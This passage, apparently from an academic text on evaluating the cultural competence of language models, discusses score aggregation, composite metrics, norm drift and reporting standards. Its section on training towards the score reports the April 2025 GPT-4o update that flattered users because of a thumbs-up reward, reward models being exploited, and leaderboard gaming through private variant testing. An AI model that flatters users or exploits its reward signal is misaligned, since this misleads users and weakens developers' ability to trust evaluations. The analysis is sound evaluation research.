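Developers usually want a single overall score, and the method used to combine scores can change which model ranks higher. For example, if model A scores 90, 90 and 30 in three cultures and model B scores 68 in each, A has the higher average (70 against 68), but B has the higher minimum (68 against 30).

| Way of combining the scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
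| Mean with equal weights | 70 | 68 |
| Mean with 10% of the weight on the third culture | 84 | 68 |
| Mean with 50% of the weight on the third culture | 60 | 68 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 62 | 68 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 68 |

More data would not settle which model is better, because the choice depends on whether very good service in two cultures makes up for bad service in the third. A developer who picks A accepts that trade-off, while one who picks B rejects it, either entirely or at this rate. With weighted means, B scores higher whenever the third culture has more than about 37% of the weight.

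Weighting by population treats each person equally, so India counts for far more than Iceland. Weighting countries equally gives each person in Iceland far more influence on the average than each person in India. Weighting by current users reflects what the developer's customers experience today, but it hides neglect. If people in the third culture stop using model A because it serves them badly, their weight falls and A's average goes up.

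Choosing a model by its lowest score protects the worst-served group, but the lowest score is also the one most affected by bad luck. Rao's team has about 35 etiquette stories for each of 75 countries. A model with a true accuracy of 70% in every country would typically score a little over 50% in its unluckiest one. Testing more countries would lower this minimum further, even if the model stayed the same. Designers who use a minimum should collect enough items in every culture and publish a margin of error for each.

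Dev and colleagues argue that the way of combining scores should depend on the purpose, and that no single number captures cultural intelligence. They suggest converting different tests into a common unit, such as the expected number of errors per N queries. If users send a share wₖ of their queries on topic k, and the model gets a share eₖ of those wrong, then

expected errors = N × Σ wₖeₖ.

Suppose 60% of queries from one country are about food, 30% ask for help with messages and 10% are about etiquette, with error rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. The developer should expect 12 + 15 + 20 = 47 errors per 1,000 queries. Etiquette produces the most errors although people ask about it least, so the developer should work on it first.

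This unit is easier to understand than a score out of 100, but it does not avoid the value choice. If the scores above are percentages of acceptable replies and the three cultures send equal numbers of queries, model A makes 300 errors per 1,000 and model B makes 320. This is the ordinary mean, expressed as errors instead of acceptable replies. The error count also treats a stiff thank-you note and an insult to a grieving family as one error each, unless the developer decides how many stiff notes equal one insult.

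Dev and colleagues also suggest measuring the "distance to first error", which widens model A's lead over model B. If errors are independent, a model with a 10% error rate makes its first one after 10 queries on average. Model A's distances are then 10, 10 and 1.4, with a mean of 7.1, while model B's distance is 3.1 in every culture. A was only slightly ahead on the ordinary mean, but its mean distance is more than twice B's, even though users in the third culture still get a bad reply from A more often than not.

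### A composite of unlike quantities

*AlignCultura* combines measures of different things, in addition to different topics. It gives each model three percentages. *Helpfulness* is the share of comparisons that the model's reply wins, according to a model judge. *Honesty* is the share of truthful replies multiplied by the share of informative ones. *Harmlessness*, despite its name, is the share of unsafe replies, so lower is better. The published averages follow the formula

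average = (helpfulness + honesty − harmlessness) / 3.

A perfect model would score (100 + 100 − 0)/3, or 66.7. CulturePark, a culturally trained model, scored 49.1, about three quarters of the maximum, though the percentage sign might lead readers to assume it was about half.

The three parts have no common unit. A win rate depends on the opponent, while an unsafe reply is unsafe regardless of what other models write. The formula nevertheless lets a higher win rate offset more unsafe replies. A model with 80% helpfulness, 77% honesty and 9% unsafe replies scores 49.3. A model with 90% helpfulness, the same honesty and 19% unsafe replies also scores 49.3, despite having more than twice as many unsafe replies.

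Multiplying the share of truthful replies by the share of informative ones to get an honesty score can also misstate how many replies are both. If 80% of replies are truthful and 80% are informative, the formula gives 64%, but the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Counting the replies that pass both tests would be just as easy, and the result would have a clear meaning.

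*AlignCultura*'s error analysis shows how much the composite score leaves out. The automatic safety checker found unsafe replies from CulturePark in 9.4% of cases, under a definition that includes biased and culturally insensitive content. The error analysis found stereotyping in 10.9% of cases and at least one cultural failure in 36.4%, so the checker must have missed some of the stereotyping. The composite also does not directly count several of the other failures.

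Small differences in the composite probably mean little as well. The builders set aside 10% of the dataset, or 150 items, for testing. On a test of that size, a helpfulness score of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and CulturePark led the next culturally trained model by only 1.2.

### Training towards the score

Once a score affects which model a developer releases, the developer has a reason to raise it by any available means. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the equivalent problem of coaching pupils for an intelligence test. The test still measures something about a pupil's intellect if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but it is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves only the test result. A developer who trains a model on etiquette stories should likewise check whether the model gives better advice in conversations with real people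 about norms the training did not include.

Every score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the finished model with the highest score causes some inflation, because its errors will tend to have been favourable. If the score's reliability among the variants is 0.64, a variant that scores 10 points above the average is probably only about 6.4 points better. Training on the score can do more damage, because it changes the model to exploit errors in the score. For example, when Maerten's team repeatedly reworded image prompts, the reward models' scores went up while people liked the pictures less.

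The best-known case involving language models is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May, the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

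The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked flattery, and it released the update. In terms of the six checks, the company took evidence of approval as evidence of quality, and it had no test of whether approval went up when the model simply agreed with people.

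Public rankings have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models, the votes produce a ranking through a version of the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2024, the researchers who run the site added terms for style:

log-odds that i beats j = (strength of i − strength of j) + Σ γₖ × (difference in style feature k).

The style features were length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment may go too far, because a longer reply can contain more useful advice. But the ranking changed enough to show that voters were partly rewarding length and formatting when they chose the better reply.

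Developers can also raise their ranking by choosing which variant to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Cohere competes with Meta and so has an interest in this finding, but the statistical problem is real. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer would be rated about 20 points too high. Fresh votes after release would remove this error, but not the advantage of a variant that suits voters' taste in style.

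The model Meta entered in the ranking also differed from the one it released. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. The downloadable version later entered at number 32. Anyone who chose the downloadable version because of the second-place result would have relied on a different model's score.

A developer can reduce these risks by keeping some items and raters out of training and using them only for a final check. It should also use different judges for training and testing, track side effects such as length and agreement with the user, and report how many variants it tried. These measures soon stop working if the developer keeps adjusting the model after each check, because the held-out items then effectively become part of the training.

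### Norms that change after the data were collected

Even an honest developer's score can become wrong as customs change. Suppose that a test has 1,000 items and that the accepted answers to 2% of them change each year. After five years, about 96 answers are out of date. A model that knows today's customs perfectly would score about 90%, while one that had memorised the original answers would score 100%. A developer who trusted the test would release the outdated model.

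Nguyen and Ahmad questioned models in May and July 2026, then compared their answers with those people had given in surveys years earlier. If a model seems more permissive than a country, some of the gap could be because the country has changed since the survey.

Ratings can differ from one round to the next even if norms have not changed. Jacobs and Wallach note that measurements can change because the instrument is unreliable or because the thing being measured has changed, as when adults become shorter with age. To tell these apart, a designer can give some of the old items to the original raters and to new raters recruited in the same way. If both groups give similar answers that differ from the old ones, opinion has probably changed. If the original raters repeat their earlier answers and the new ones disagree, the designer may have recruited a different kind of person, or a younger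 generation may see the matter differently.

Dev and colleagues propose storing cultural knowledge separately from the test questions to make updating easier. If a custom changes, the designer corrects one entry and regenerates the questions that depend on it. For this to work, each entry needs a source and a date. The designer should also keep the old version and test some models on both. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether a change in a model's score came from the model or from the new answers.

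Retiring an item also means judging whose norm counts, because customs rarely change everywhere at once. A practice that students in Shanghai have dropped may still matter to their grandparents. People within a community may also be trying to change a norm, as in the objection about oppressive norms. A designer can record both answers and which groups give them, instead of treating the newer one as correct.

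### What a report should state

Several recent proposals call for evaluators to publish more than a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls for them to state the intended interpretation, the population, the procedure and the decision the result should inform. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reading a score as alignment with a particular population under particular conditions, not as a timeless measure of human values. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on individual items, which would have exposed the problem with Neutral stories that Singh and colleagues later found in the etiquette test.

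These details matter most to people who make decisions from a score without having built the test. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) objects to buying AI systems on the basis of general rankings that leave out some communities' knowledge. Dev and colleagues worry that users will take a high score for cultural intelligence as a guarantee that a system is safe and suitable for them. A report on a test of dinner etiquette in Egypt, for example, should state:

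- the construct, including what it leaves out, such as "judging whether a guest behaved acceptably, but not writing polite messages";
- the population whose judgement the score represents, by region, language and age, and which people had no way of taking part;
- the dates on which people gave their answers and the designer tested the models, with the exact version of each model;
- the raters' number, recruitment, instructions and knowledge of who wrote the replies, or, for a model judge, its version, its prompt and how well it matched people from each community;
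- the agreement between raters, with the response distribution for each item and separate results for groups that disagree;
- the uncertainty of each score and of the differences between models, allowing for the choice of items, raters and wordings, as well as the number of variants that the developer tried;
- the permitted uses, such as comparing two models' advice to dinner guests in Cairo, and uses that the evidence does not support, such as approving a model for Egyptian hospitals.
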